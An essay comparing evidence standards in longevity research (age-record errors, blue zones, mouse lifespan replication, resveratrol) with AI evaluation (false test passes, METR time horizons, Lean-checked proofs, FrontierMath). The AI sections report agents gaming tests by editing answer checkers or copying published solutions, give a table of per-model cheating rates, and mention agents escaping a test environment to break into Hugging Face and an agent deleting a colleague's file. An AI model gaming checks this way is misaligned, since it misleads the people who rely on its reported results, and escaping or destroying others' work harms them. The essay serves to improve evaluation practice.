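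Vaid stored the plans in the project's own files and will release them only when a journal publishes the article, so until then outsiders have to take the registration on trust. Thomas and colleagues used a public registry, as did *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research that also lists where it departed from its plan.

Reporting checklists require less and are easier to adopt. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose one for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under it, a report should give the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the average and highest scores, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. A developer may prefer a low score on these tests because it makes the model look safer, so the checklist has to guard against too little effort as well as too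 much. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers an earlier step, whether the people who built a test registered its design first. A checklist shows what a developer chose but not when, so if a report gives the average of five runs, only a registered plan can rule out an unreported sixth.

*Reproducibility* (2025) recommends preregistration for AI research and acknowledges that it can cause stress and make projects longer, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. Vaid's experiments suggest that it slows exploratory work less than critics usually claim. In one, a warning from an honest agent had no effect when it appeared as a note in the team's shared record. In the next, a warning in the team chat sharply reduced cheating. These results suggested that the channel mattered, so Vaid registered a new experiment to compare the two directly. A follow-up like this would take a mouse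 laboratory about three years, but an AI laboratory can often run one in days.

Competition is a more serious obstacle. A developer that reports every score it registered may look worse than a rival that has a weaker model but publishes only its best scores. Medical researchers faced a similar problem until leading journals made registration a condition of publication. Leaderboard operators and large customers could likewise require AI developers to register their evaluations.

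## What a single success proves

Some of the most striking claims in longevity science and AI rest on a single case. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman, died in 1997 aged 122, the greatest age on record. If the record is right, it proves that a person can live for 122 years. This is an existence claim, which says that something has happened at least once. One genuine case is enough to prove it. One case can't prove a reliability claim, which gives a rate, such as the share of people who reach 110 or the share of tasks of some kind that an AI system completes. It also can't prove a causal claim, which gives a reason, such as that Calment's diet kept her alive or that a model solved a problem without copying the answer. Even for an existence claim, someone has to show that the case is genuine, which is hardest when genuine cases are rare.

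### Why most records of extreme age could be false

Suppose that 1 person in a million lives to 110, and that the records wrongly show another 1 in 10,000 as having done so. A clerk may have misread a date, or a family may have hidden a death to keep collecting a pension. Among 100 million people there will be 100 true cases and 10,000 false ones, so the share of these records that are true is

100 ÷ (100 + 10,000) ≈ 1 percent

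The registrars got 99.99 percent of people right, and still only about one record in 100 is true.

Saul Newman, a researcher at Oxford, has written a series of papers on this problem. *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus* (Newman, 2018) shows that rare age errors become more common among the survivors as a group gets older. Newman took French women born in the same year as Calment and introduced ten-year age errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000 when the women were 50. By a recorded age of 100, more than 13 percent of the survivors were really younger, because a woman recorded as 100 who is really 90 has had ten fewer years of old age to survive. Newman's figures imply that the error made a woman about 150 times as likely to reach her recorded hundredth birthday.

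This matters for a scientific dispute as well as for record books. Death rates climb steeply through adult life but seem to level off among the very old, and some researchers took this as a sign that aging slows or stops. Newman found that the leveling was weakest in countries with the best records and disappeared after he adjusted for region, infant mortality and the registration of births and deaths.

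Newman (2018), in *Plane inclinations*, then applied the argument to a study of Italians who had died after the age of 105. The demographer Kenneth Wachter, one of that study's authors, replied with a simple calculation. Wachter (2018), in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*, starts with the number of people who truly reach 100, A, and the overall rate of age errors, p. In Newman's model a quarter of the errors make someone ten years too old, and hardly any real 100-year-olds live another ten years, so

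false 110-year-olds = A × p ÷ 4

true 110-year-olds = A × 0.000064 × (1 − p)

Wachter concludes that almost none of the Italian 110-year-olds would be real. That is slightly too strong, since the formulas imply that about 5 percent would be real at the higher of Newman's two error rates and 20 percent at the lower. But the objection stands, because researchers had copies of the birth entries for every Italian over 110 in the study. Officials wrote these entries in date order, in a separate bound volume for each year and town, so a clerk could hardly have put someone in the wrong decade.

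*Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, a 2019 comment, accepts Wachter's point about the model but agrees with Newman about the general danger. It notes that the published study gave few details of how anyone had checked the ages of people listed as 105 to 109, who were the great majority of its subjects. The Italian death rate also dips at exactly 100, probably because some people in their nineties had rounded up their ages.

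### Checking the registers

The best-known places affected by this argument are the blue zones, a few regions where unusually many people are said to live past 90 or 100. Austad and Pes (2025), in *The validity of Blue Zones demography*, defend four of them: part of Sardinia, Okinawa in Japan, the Nicoya peninsula in Costa Rica and the Greek island of Ikaria. Pes first described the Sardinian zone. They agree with Newman that most people who claim an extreme age are wrong about it, but argue that demographers know this and have removed the false cases.

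In Sardinia, researchers compared civil records going back to 1866 with church registers and reconstructed every family in six villages. Parents there often gave a baby the name of a child who had recently died, and the researchers found that a woman recorded as dying at 110 had been confused with an older sister of the same name and was three years younger than recorded. In Nicoya, a team checked 35 supposed centenarians against birth registers and found that one man who claimed to be 107 was not yet 100.

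If such checks expose 99.9 percent of the 10,000 false cases in the invented example and reject none of the 100 true ones, only 10 false cases are left, and 91 percent of the remaining records are correct. The argument is also much weaker for 100-year-olds than for 110-year-olds, unless the local records are far worse. In the Sardinian villages, about 0.5 percent of people born between 1880 and 1900 reached 100. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, about 98 percent of those recorded as centenarians would be genuine even without any checks.

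Newman thinks the recorded ages of centenarians are often wrong. He told Michigan Public (2024) that the best predictor of where centenarians live within Okinawa is where American bombing burned the birth records. He added that no machine can measure a person's age from their body, so consistently wrong paperwork goes undetected. Austad and Pes reply that copies of the old Okinawan records survived on microfilm. They also cite a check of 52 Okinawan centenarians, in which the stated age matched the documents for 49. The sample is small enough that the true error rate could be as high as 16 percent, but even that couldn't explain why Okinawa had about twice as many centenarians per head as the rest of Japan. The evidence for Ikaria is thinner, because many of its oldest residents had no birth record and researchers relied partly on interviews.

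On balance, the Sardinian ages look sound and the others are more open to question. But accurate ages don't show how common long life is in a place, or why. In *A new blue zone?*, Pes, Austad and colleagues (2026) found birth records for all the centenarians in Bolotana, another Sardinian village. They estimate that a 70-year-old woman there has a 13.8 percent chance of reaching 100, compared with 3.5 percent in Italy as a whole. The village is so small that the uncertainty range runs from 7.3 to 23.8 percent. The advantage was also smaller between 2015 and 2019. The researchers, one of whom works for the company Blue Zones, call the village only a candidate blue zone.

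The causal claim is even weaker. Companies and authors sell blue-zone diets on the basis that people in these places live long and eat a lot of plants. *Climbing the longevity pyramid*, a review of ways to prevent disease, warns that recording what a long-lived population eats doesn't show that the food makes them live long. They also walk a lot and see their neighbors often. Austad and Pes say Okinawa no longer qualifies as a blue zone, and they attribute this to war and a Western way of life. That is another causal claim about a handful of places, and it would be just as hard to test.

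### The book and its critics

In October 2026 Newman published *Morbid: Debunking Modern Longevity Science*. The distributor's page, Penguin Random House's *Morbid*, claims that the book debunks blue zones and that "five decades of research on human longevity is moot." Science News' *Morbid doesn’t want you to fall for antiaging hype* praised the book as a salient takedown. 虎嗅网's *剑桥高级研究员：现在的长寿研究，通通都是垃圾* (2026) reports that Newman called for the closure of the US National Institute on Aging in an interview to promote the book.

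The health economist Jason Fletcher was less impressed by *Morbid*. In *The long standing dumpster fire of ‘longevity science’ books* (2026), he agrees that errors in birth dates threaten research on centenarians, blue zones and whether human life has an upper limit. But this material takes up only about a third of the book and repeats Newman's papers. Much of the rest describes longevity companies that went bankrupt, and Fletcher points out that most new ideas fail, which is no reason to stop trying. He concludes that the book does not debunk longevity science, because many researchers regard centenarians and blue zones as a sideshow.

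Fletcher is right about the book's scope. Laboratories record when each mouse is born, so the evidence that rapamycin lengthens their lives doesn't depend on old birth certificates, and neither do drug trials. Some of the rapamycin evidence comes from a program run by the institute that Newman wants to close. Newman has a strong argument about one kind of evidence, but the subtitle extends it to a whole field.

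### Experiments on oneself

A person who tries a treatment on himself knows his own age but has no control group. Bryan Johnson, who made his fortune in online payments, is famous for trying to slow his own aging. *Silicon Valley's longevity biohackers are engaged in a dangerous experiment* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how he took rapamycin for about five years, varying the dose and schedule. He stopped in September 2024 because of skin infections, abnormal blood fats, high blood sugar and a faster resting heart rate.

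Johnson wrote that his team suspected rapamycin because it had found no other cause, and stopped the drug because changing the dose had made no difference. The suspicion was reasonable, since rapamycin suppresses the immune system. But if rapamycin were to blame, a lower dose would probably have helped at least a little, so the lack of any difference is slight evidence that it wasn't the cause. Johnson also often changes the rest of his regimen, which has included peptides, other drugs and infusions of plasma from his son. Any of these, or aging, could have caused some of the problems.

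Johnson could have tested the suspicion properly by keeping everything else constant for 16 months, grouped into eight pairs. For each pair, someone else would have tossed a coin to decide which month he took rapamycin and which month he took an identical placebo. If the drug had no effect on blood sugar, the chance that his blood sugar would be higher in the rapamycin month of all eight pairs is 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256. A trial on one person can therefore support a causal claim about an effect that comes and goes quickly, though only for that person.

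This design can't test whether a treatment lengthens life, because each person lives only once. The investor Peter Thiel said in 2014 that he was taking growth hormone in the hope of living to 120. If he reaches 120, it will show that a man who took growth hormone can live that long, but not that the hormone helped, since he might have lived as long or longer without it.

### Passes that aren't solutions

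The arithmetic that undermines records of extreme age also applies to AI tests. If a model truly solves 1 percent of a set of very hard tasks and passes another 4 percent through flaws in the tests, for instance by editing the file that checks the answer, only one in five of its passes is real. If it truly solves 80 percent of an easier set and passes another 4 percent through such flaws, about 95 percent of its passes are real. Checking therefore matters most for the first success on a task that no AI system could do before, which is also the success most likely to make the news.

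With enough attempts, flaws can produce a success for a model that has no ability at all. If each of 100 tasks gives such a model a 4 percent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every run examined. In the ordinary condition, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved only 26.1 percent of tasks without cheating, so 37 percent of the passes were false. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing software's files. The stricter of two warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still got passes by cheating. Solutions to these tasks were online, so the share of false passes is probably higher than it would be on new tasks.

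Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file another team was using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

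| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these rates were also the rates of false passes on the very hard tasks, and every model truly solved 1 percent of them, about 56 percent of GPT-6.2 Astra's passes would be real, compared with fewer than 2 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The actual figures would be different, because Gray Swan used ordinary tasks and not every attempt to cheat earns a pass. Still, a claim that a model has solved a task for the first time deserves more trust for some models than for others.

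A model's rate also depends on its circumstances. Vaid found that when agents' instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could have copied anyone. A low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

Evaluators have two main ways to find false passes, both similar to what demographers do with registers. The first is to review the record of what the agent did. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, uses a second AI model for this and treats the resulting rates as minimums, since that model can miss things. The second is to plant a flaw in the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a well-known set of programming tasks so that each contains a tempting shortcut that leaves a trace when an agent takes it. No one has to judge whether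 the agent took the planted shortcut, but an agent that finds a different flaw may still go unnoticed.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that something can happen. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That one incident proved that such break-ins are possible, and a security team would be foolish to wait for a reliable estimate of how often they happen before acting on it. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving (*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*). If even a few are accurate, they show that agents sometimes destroy people's work. But the collection can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many millions of times people used agents without incident.

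### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a single success that the developer chose to show. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. Google had given the model still images and typed prompts, then edited the answers into a smooth conversation. In one scene the model appeared to recognize a game of rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, but the prompt had included a hint that it was a game. The model gave correct answers, so the video was evidence of some ability, but not of the ability to follow live video and speech.

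In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer, with a video of it completing a paid job from a freelancing website. The programmer Carl Brown reviewed the video and found that Devin had not delivered what the customer asked for, and that some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written itself. Cognition also reported that Devin resolved 13.9 percent of the problems on a standard programming benchmark, which was a record at the time but still meant failing about six times in seven. Devin later completed three of 20 tasks set by the research company Answer.AI.

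Even an honest, unedited video proves little about reliability. A system that works one time in ten has a 90 percent chance of producing at least one successful take in 22 tries. Viewers would learn much more if the developer let an outsider choose the task on the spot, or stated how many takes it recorded.

These episodes are old and a poor guide to today's agents, which routinely complete software jobs far longer than Devin's. Developers still publish edited clips, but the more interesting question now is how long a job an agent can finish, and how reliably.

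### Half the time or four times in five

METR answers both parts of that question with one number, the time horizon. It pays skilled people to do a large set of software and research tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80 percent of the time. Task length is the time a person would need, and the agent may work much faster.

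The curve has the form

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b is how sharply success falls each time the length doubles. Take an invented agent with h of 8 hours and b of 0.7.

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

An announcement that this agent can do a full day's work would be true in the sense that it sometimes can, but it would succeed only half the time. A company that could tolerate one failure in five should give it two-hour tasks, and one that could tolerate only one failure in 100 should almost never use it without supervision. The estimate for 99 percent reliability relies on the far end of the curve, where the data are sparse. An agent that succeeds half the time can still be very useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot,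 since one can run it again.

METR's tasks are too easy to measure the latest agents well. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks take a person that long. Understanding AI reports that the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When an agent passes nearly every task, METR has almost no failures from which to estimate the agent's limit. The result also depends on which tasks METR includes, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it revised the set.

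False passes cause even more trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the time horizons METR got by treating those runs in different ways.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | about 11 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the most natural choice for someone who needs the work done, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task without cheating.

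### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics provides the best case for taking a single success seriously, although that case began with an embarrassing mistake. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which ones are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers, and Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

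OpenAI was right that these problems had solutions, but wrong that GPT-5 had solved them. Finding a forgotten proof in an obscure paper is useful to mathematicians, and would have been worth announcing instead.

A year later, AI systems were solving major open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version of the proof in Lean followed a day later. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something already proved.

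One success is enough here, even if successes are rare, because a sound checker almost never passes a false proof. To use invented numbers, suppose that an AI system produces a correct proof in only 1 of every 10,000 attempts, and that Lean's kernel wrongly accepts 1 attempt in a billion. Then 99.999 percent of the proofs that pass will be correct. With extreme ages, errors are more common than true cases. Correct proofs in Lean may be just as rare as true extreme ages, but false proofs that pass the check are far rarer. Anyone with a computer can also rerun the check without trusting the company that found the proof.

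People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. If a theorem is about numbers that meet a condition no number can meet, Lean will correctly accept a proof of it, but the theorem will be worthless. For a famous conjecture, specialists can compare a page or so of definitions with the usual ones, which is much easier than reading a proof of several hundred pages. They should also confirm that the proof adds no new axioms and leaves no gaps. Lean can list both automatically.

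The kernel doesn't check where a proof came from. If GPT-5 had translated the ten published Erdős solutions into Lean, all ten would have passed. Copying is unlikely for the local smoothing conjecture, because specialists had worked on it for decades and would have known of an existing proof. But with any proof, people may have helped by choosing a promising approach, breaking the problem into steps or discarding bad attempts, and the finished file wouldn't show it. The report that GPT-6 Astra "helped" improve the bound on gaps between primes leaves open how much of the work Astra did. A developer would have to publish the prompts and a log of the run to show how much people contributed.

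A single success also doesn't show how often a system succeeds or how much a success costs. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers, using an Anthropic model that is not public. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. That gives some idea of how long the work took, but not what the computing cost or how many other conjectures the system had tried without success. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a month's budget on such a run would want to know whether the system had proved one conjecture out of two or one out of two hundred.

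## Independent replication

Anyone with a computer can recheck a proof in Lean, but checking a mouse experiment or a benchmark run means repeating at least part of the work. This is called replication, and it can catch faults the original team never knew about, such as a batch of sick mice or a broken test. Despite its hype, longevity science has an unusually good replication program, and AI evaluation has no real equivalent.

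### What counts as a replication

People use the word for several kinds of check, which catch different faults.

| What the checker does | In aging research | In AI evaluation | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the analysis on the same data | Recalculates survival from a laboratory's list of deaths | Regrades a model's saved answers | Errors in calculation, or a result that depends on one choice of method |
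| Repeats the experiment | Gives the same drug to new mice | Runs the same model on the same benchmark again | Luck, and mistakes made the first time |
| Tests the same claim by another method | Examines the organs of treated mice instead of counting deaths | Gives the model new tasks that need the same ability | Flaws in the original design |

Jiang and colleagues applied a different statistical test to old metformin data. Such a reanalysis can't show whether a new group of mice would live longer on the drug. Repeating an experiment can also miss problems. For example, a model that has memorized a benchmark's answers will score just as well the second time. A new method can detect this, but if it gives a different result, either the claim or the new method could be wrong.

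It also matters who repeats an experiment. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work. A laboratory with a hidden flaw in its methods gets positive results for 80 of the working drugs, but also for 270 of the 900 useless ones, so only 23 percent of its positive results are correct. If it repeats those experiments with the same flaw, all 270 useless drugs may pass again, along with 64 of the working ones, which would lower the share of correct results to 19 percent. If a laboratory without the flaw repeats the experiments instead, only about 7 of the useless drugs pass by luck, and 90 percent of the drugs that pass both times work.

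### How the Interventions Testing Program works

The US National Institute on Aging's Interventions Testing Program has tested drugs on mice for more than 20 years. *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's procedure, which is roughly as follows.

1. Each year, outside scientists propose compounds. Reviewers assess the proposals in two rounds and choose those with the strongest evidence.
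2. The program breeds UM-HET3 mice, which differ genetically from one another as human siblings do. A drug is therefore less likely to succeed or fail because of a quirk of one inbred strain.
3. Three sites run the experiment at the same time: the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio. They follow the same written procedures for food, breeding, housing and monitoring.
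4. Each site typically gives a drug to about 50 males and 45 females and compares them with about 100 untreated mice of each sex.
5. Analysts combine the three sites and compare survival separately for males and females. The combined figure is always the main result, so nobody can pick the most flattering site afterwards.
6. The program publishes the result, whether the drug lengthened life, shortened it or did nothing.

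Requiring a significant result at every site would reject most drugs that work. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reports that the program uses enough mice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in lifespan even if one site produces no data. If the sites are the same size, this implies a chance of about 93 percent with all three sites combined, but only about 51 percent at any single site. All three would reach significance separately just 13 percent of the time. For example, males treated with epicatechin, a compound found in cocoa, tended to live longer at every site, but the difference was significant only in the combined data, where they lived about 5 percent longer.

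### The program's record

Strong and colleagues count 14 successes among the first 60 compounds and three more in a new batch of six, which makes 17 out of 66, or about a quarter. That rate is sobering because experts had selected these compounds for their promising earlier evidence. Some of the successes are probably luck. If all 66 compounds were useless, about three would still show a significant benefit in one sex or the other.

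The program therefore retests some of its own successes. By 2025 it had retested six compounds, usually at a different dose or starting age, and five lengthened life again. The exception was aspirin, which had been retested only at higher doses.

Most of the successful drugs work only in males, including eight of the first 14 and all three new ones. Austad and colleagues say the reason is unclear. For the diabetes drug canagliflozin, one possibility is that old females have about three times as much of it in their blood as old males, which may be toxic.

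Another possible reason is that male UM-HET3 mice are more likely to die early. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* (Arends, Ashbrook and colleagues, 2026) found that females outlived males by 81 days overall, but that this advantage disappeared among mice that survived to 725 days. A drug that prevented some early male deaths would lengthen the average male life even if it didn't slow aging. This is an inference, but it fits the finding that most drugs that work only in males raise the median lifespan without raising the age by which 90 percent of the mice have died. In the latest batch, the three successful drugs raised the male median from 794 days to between 836 and 864, still below the 870 days of untreated females. However, two of the three also raised the 90 percent age, so early deaths can't be the whole explanation.

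### Same protocol, different results

The sites can get very different results even when they follow identical procedures. In the program's first test of 17-α-estradiol, a weak form of estrogen, the median male lifespan rose by 28 percent in Texas but by only 3 percent at the other two sites. If the Texas laboratory had been working alone, it would have reported one of the largest effects ever seen in mice. Strong, Miller and colleagues (2016) report in *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist* that when the program tripled the dose, the gains were 26, 9 and 23 percent, all significant, with a combined gain of 19 percent. Five years later, the program started treatment in middle age and again found a 19 percent gain. The treated males lived 933 days in that experiment and 925 in the one before.

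An earlier study had reported that old mice lived about 5 percent longer on nicotinamide riboside, a popular supplement. Harrison, Strong and colleagues (2021) report in *17‐a‐estradiol late in life extends lifespan in aging UM‐HET3 male mice* that females on the supplement had lifespans 10 percent longer than controls at the Jackson Laboratory and 7 percent shorter in Michigan. Both differences were statistically significant, but they canceled out in the combined data. If the two laboratories had worked separately, they could have published opposite findings.

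In an earlier study, eight mice treated with fisetin, a plant compound sold as a senolytic, lived a median of 30 months, compared with 27 for eight controls. The program gave fisetin to more than 500 mice on two schedules and found no significant benefit (Harrison, Strong and colleagues, 2023, *Astaxanthin and meclizine extend lifespan in UM-HET3 male mice*). On one schedule, males lived 14 percent longer than controls at the Jackson Laboratory, where controls lived only 667 days, but 1 percent longer in Texas, where controls lived 794 days. The increase was larger where the controls died younger, which is the kind of pattern the 900-day rule is meant to catch.

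The 2023 paper also shows why a negative result needs checking. The laboratories measured how much of each drug was in the food, and dimethyl fumarate averaged 35 percent of the intended amount. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the planned dose. AI evaluators should check disappointing scores in a similar way, since a crashed tool or too short a time limit can make a good model look bad.

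The program's biggest drawback is that it is slow. Results for the 2021 group of mice appeared in September 2025, and the experiment can't be sped up because it ends when the mice die. The program also can't show whether a drug works in people, however many sites get the same result in mice.

### Resveratrol and the $720 million purchase

Resveratrol, which occurs in grapes and wine, was once the most famous anti-aging compound. Researchers had screened more than 20,000 molecules for ones that activate SIRT1, an enzyme they thought might explain the benefits of eating less, and resveratrol activated it most strongly. It then lengthened the lives of yeast, worms, flies and a species of fish, although one group found no significant effect in worms or flies.

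In November 2006, *Resveratrol improves health and survival of mice on a high-calorie diet*, by Baur, Pearson and colleagues, reported an experiment on middle-aged male mice. Some ate a diet with 60 percent of its calories from fat, either with or without resveratrol, and others ate ordinary food. By the age of 114 weeks, 58 percent of the mice on the fatty diet alone had died, compared with 42 percent of those that also got resveratrol. The treated mice also had healthier livers, responded better to insulin and kept their balance better on a rotating rod. A press release from the US National Institutes of Health, *Study Demonstrates Improved Health, Survival In Aged Overweight Male Mice on Resveratrol* (2006), understated the deaths in the resveratrol group, putting them at less than a third.

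The evidence supported the fairly narrow claim that resveratrol protects male mice of one strain from the effects of a very fatty diet. Mice on ordinary food without the drug did as well as the treated mice, with 42 percent dead at the same age. Most treated mice were still alive, and Baur and colleagues wrote that they could not yet predict how much longer the mice would live. In the press release, the director of the National Institute on Aging cautioned that the study covered only male mice and that much remained unknown about the drug's effects in people.

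David Sinclair, one of the two lead researchers, had founded Sirtris Pharmaceuticals to develop drugs that act on enzymes like SIRT1. GlaxoSmithKline agreed to buy the company for $720 million in April 2008 and announced on June 6 that the purchase was complete. On July 3, the same research group published a follow-up study in mice on ordinary food, as NIH reported at the time.

The follow-up, *Resveratrol Delays Age-Related Deterioration and Mimics Transcriptional Aspects of Dietary Restriction*, by Pearson, Baur and colleagues (2008), found that treated mice had fewer cataracts, denser bones and better coordination. Gene activity in several organs also shifted towards that of mice on a restricted diet. But the treated mice did not live longer. Anyone judging resveratrol by these markers would have expected a clear success, so this is another surrogate failure, though a less harmful one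 than CAST. Sinclair and a Sirtris employee were among the authors, and they deserve credit for publishing the result.

The Interventions Testing Program then tested two doses of resveratrol in both sexes at all three sites. *Rapamycin, but not resveratrol or simvastatin, extends life span* (Miller, Harrison and colleagues, 2011) reports that resveratrol had no significant effect on survival. Baur and Sinclair also co-wrote this paper, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of rivals.

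The program did not strictly repeat the 2006 experiment, though, because it didn't use the same mice or feed them the same fatty diet. It tested the broader claim that most people had taken from that experiment, that resveratrol lengthens life. *Effects of Long-Term Feeding of the Polyphenols Resveratrol and Kaempferol*, a 2014 study, came closer to a true repeat, and resveratrol did not change the survival of mice on its high-calorie diet. But half the mice on that diet had died by 15 months, whereas median survival in 2006 was 108 weeks, or about 25 months, so the diet or the mice must have been very different. Good experiments have therefore failed to support the broad claim, but none has successfully repeated or clearly refuted the original result in mice on a fatty diet. *The goal of geroscience is life extension*, a 2021 review, similarly concludes that resveratrol may undo the harm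 of a fatty diet but doesn't extend a normal lifespan.

GlaxoSmithKline ended a trial of its resveratrol formulation in cancer patients, according to Xconomy's *GlaxoSmithKline Halts Development Of Sirtris Pharmaceuticals’s Resveratrol*. In March 2013 it closed the Sirtris site, where 60 employees remained. The company said the research had been highly successful and would continue in its other laboratories (Xconomy, *GlaxoSmithKline Shuts Down Sirtris, Five Years After $720M Buyout*, 2013). Sirtris's former chief executive had often said that Sirtris never meant to sell an anti-aging pill, partly because the trials would take too long. Sirtris wanted to develop drugs for diseases such as diabetes, so the mouse lifespans alone don't show that GlaxoSmithKline was wrong to buy it. But much of the excitement around Sirtris came from the idea of a fountain of youth, and nobody had yet replicated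 the mouse result behind that idea.

### Why researchers trust rapamycin in mice

The 2011 paper that found no effect for resveratrol reported that rapamycin, given from nine months of age, lengthened median lifespan by 10 percent in male mice and 18 percent in females. This repeated a finding from *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice* (2009), which reported an effect at all three sites when treatment began at 600 days, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. *Rapamycin-mediated lifespan increase in mice is dose and sex dependent* then reported gains of 23 percent in males and 26 percent in females at three times the earlier dose. If the earlier results had been luck, the effect would not be expected to grow with the dose.

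At least twelve groups outside the program have also studied rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, and Lamming calls the drug the most reproducible compound in the field. Those groups used their own mice and methods, so a flaw unique to the program can't explain its results.

Researchers have also used another method to test whether rapamycin slows aging. As with the fasting mice, the longer lives could simply reflect less cancer, which kills about 80 percent of UM-HET3 mice. Austad and colleagues describe a study that examined the organs of 22-month-old mice, most of which would have lived a good while longer, for ten kinds of damage that become more common with age. Cancer prevention wouldn't explain why nine were less common in the mice on rapamycin, five of them significantly, including changes in the heart and tendons.

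### What worm laboratories had to agree on

Laboratories often failed to get each other's results in worms, even though worm experiments take weeks instead of years and should be easy to repeat. This happened even when they tried hard to find out why. *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species* lists some suggested reasons, such as incomplete descriptions of methods and differences in reagents, technique and statistics.

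The National Institute on Aging set up a worm counterpart to the mouse program, with laboratories at Rutgers University, the Buck Institute and the University of Oregon. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* reports that the three laboratories choose compounds together, follow common protocols and put their data on a public website. *Metformin treatment of diverse Caenorhabditis species reveals the importance of genetic background* adds that they use identical materials and techniques. The heads of the laboratories, Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips, recalled in *Nature* in 2017 that they had to settle some surprisingly basic matters. For example, one laboratory had been counting a worm's age from hatching, and others from egg-laying.

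After this work, the laboratories' results agreed well on average. *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* reports tests of ten compounds on 22 worm strains from three species. Six compounds lengthened life in at least one strain, and a dye called Thioflavin T worked well across the strains. But results still varied a lot from one trial to the next. Counting more worms in one trial can't fix this, because all the worms in a trial share whatever was unusual about that batch, so the laboratories had to repeat the whole trial several times.

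Two groups that report a score on the same AI benchmark may have used different time limits, tools or rules for accepting an answer. In November 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The US Commerce Department warned in its account of the test that small differences in method could affect the results, as the worm laboratories had found.

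### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored over 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. No earlier model had passed 2 percent. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the announcement, and apologized for not being more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems or solutions. There was no evidence that it had broken the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

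When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10 percent, some 15 points below OpenAI's figure. The difference was too big to be luck. OpenAI's figure probably came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290, which gives the difference a standard error of about 3.7 points. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing time, a better harness or a different set of problems. The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, confirmed that the released model was different and had been tuned for use in products.

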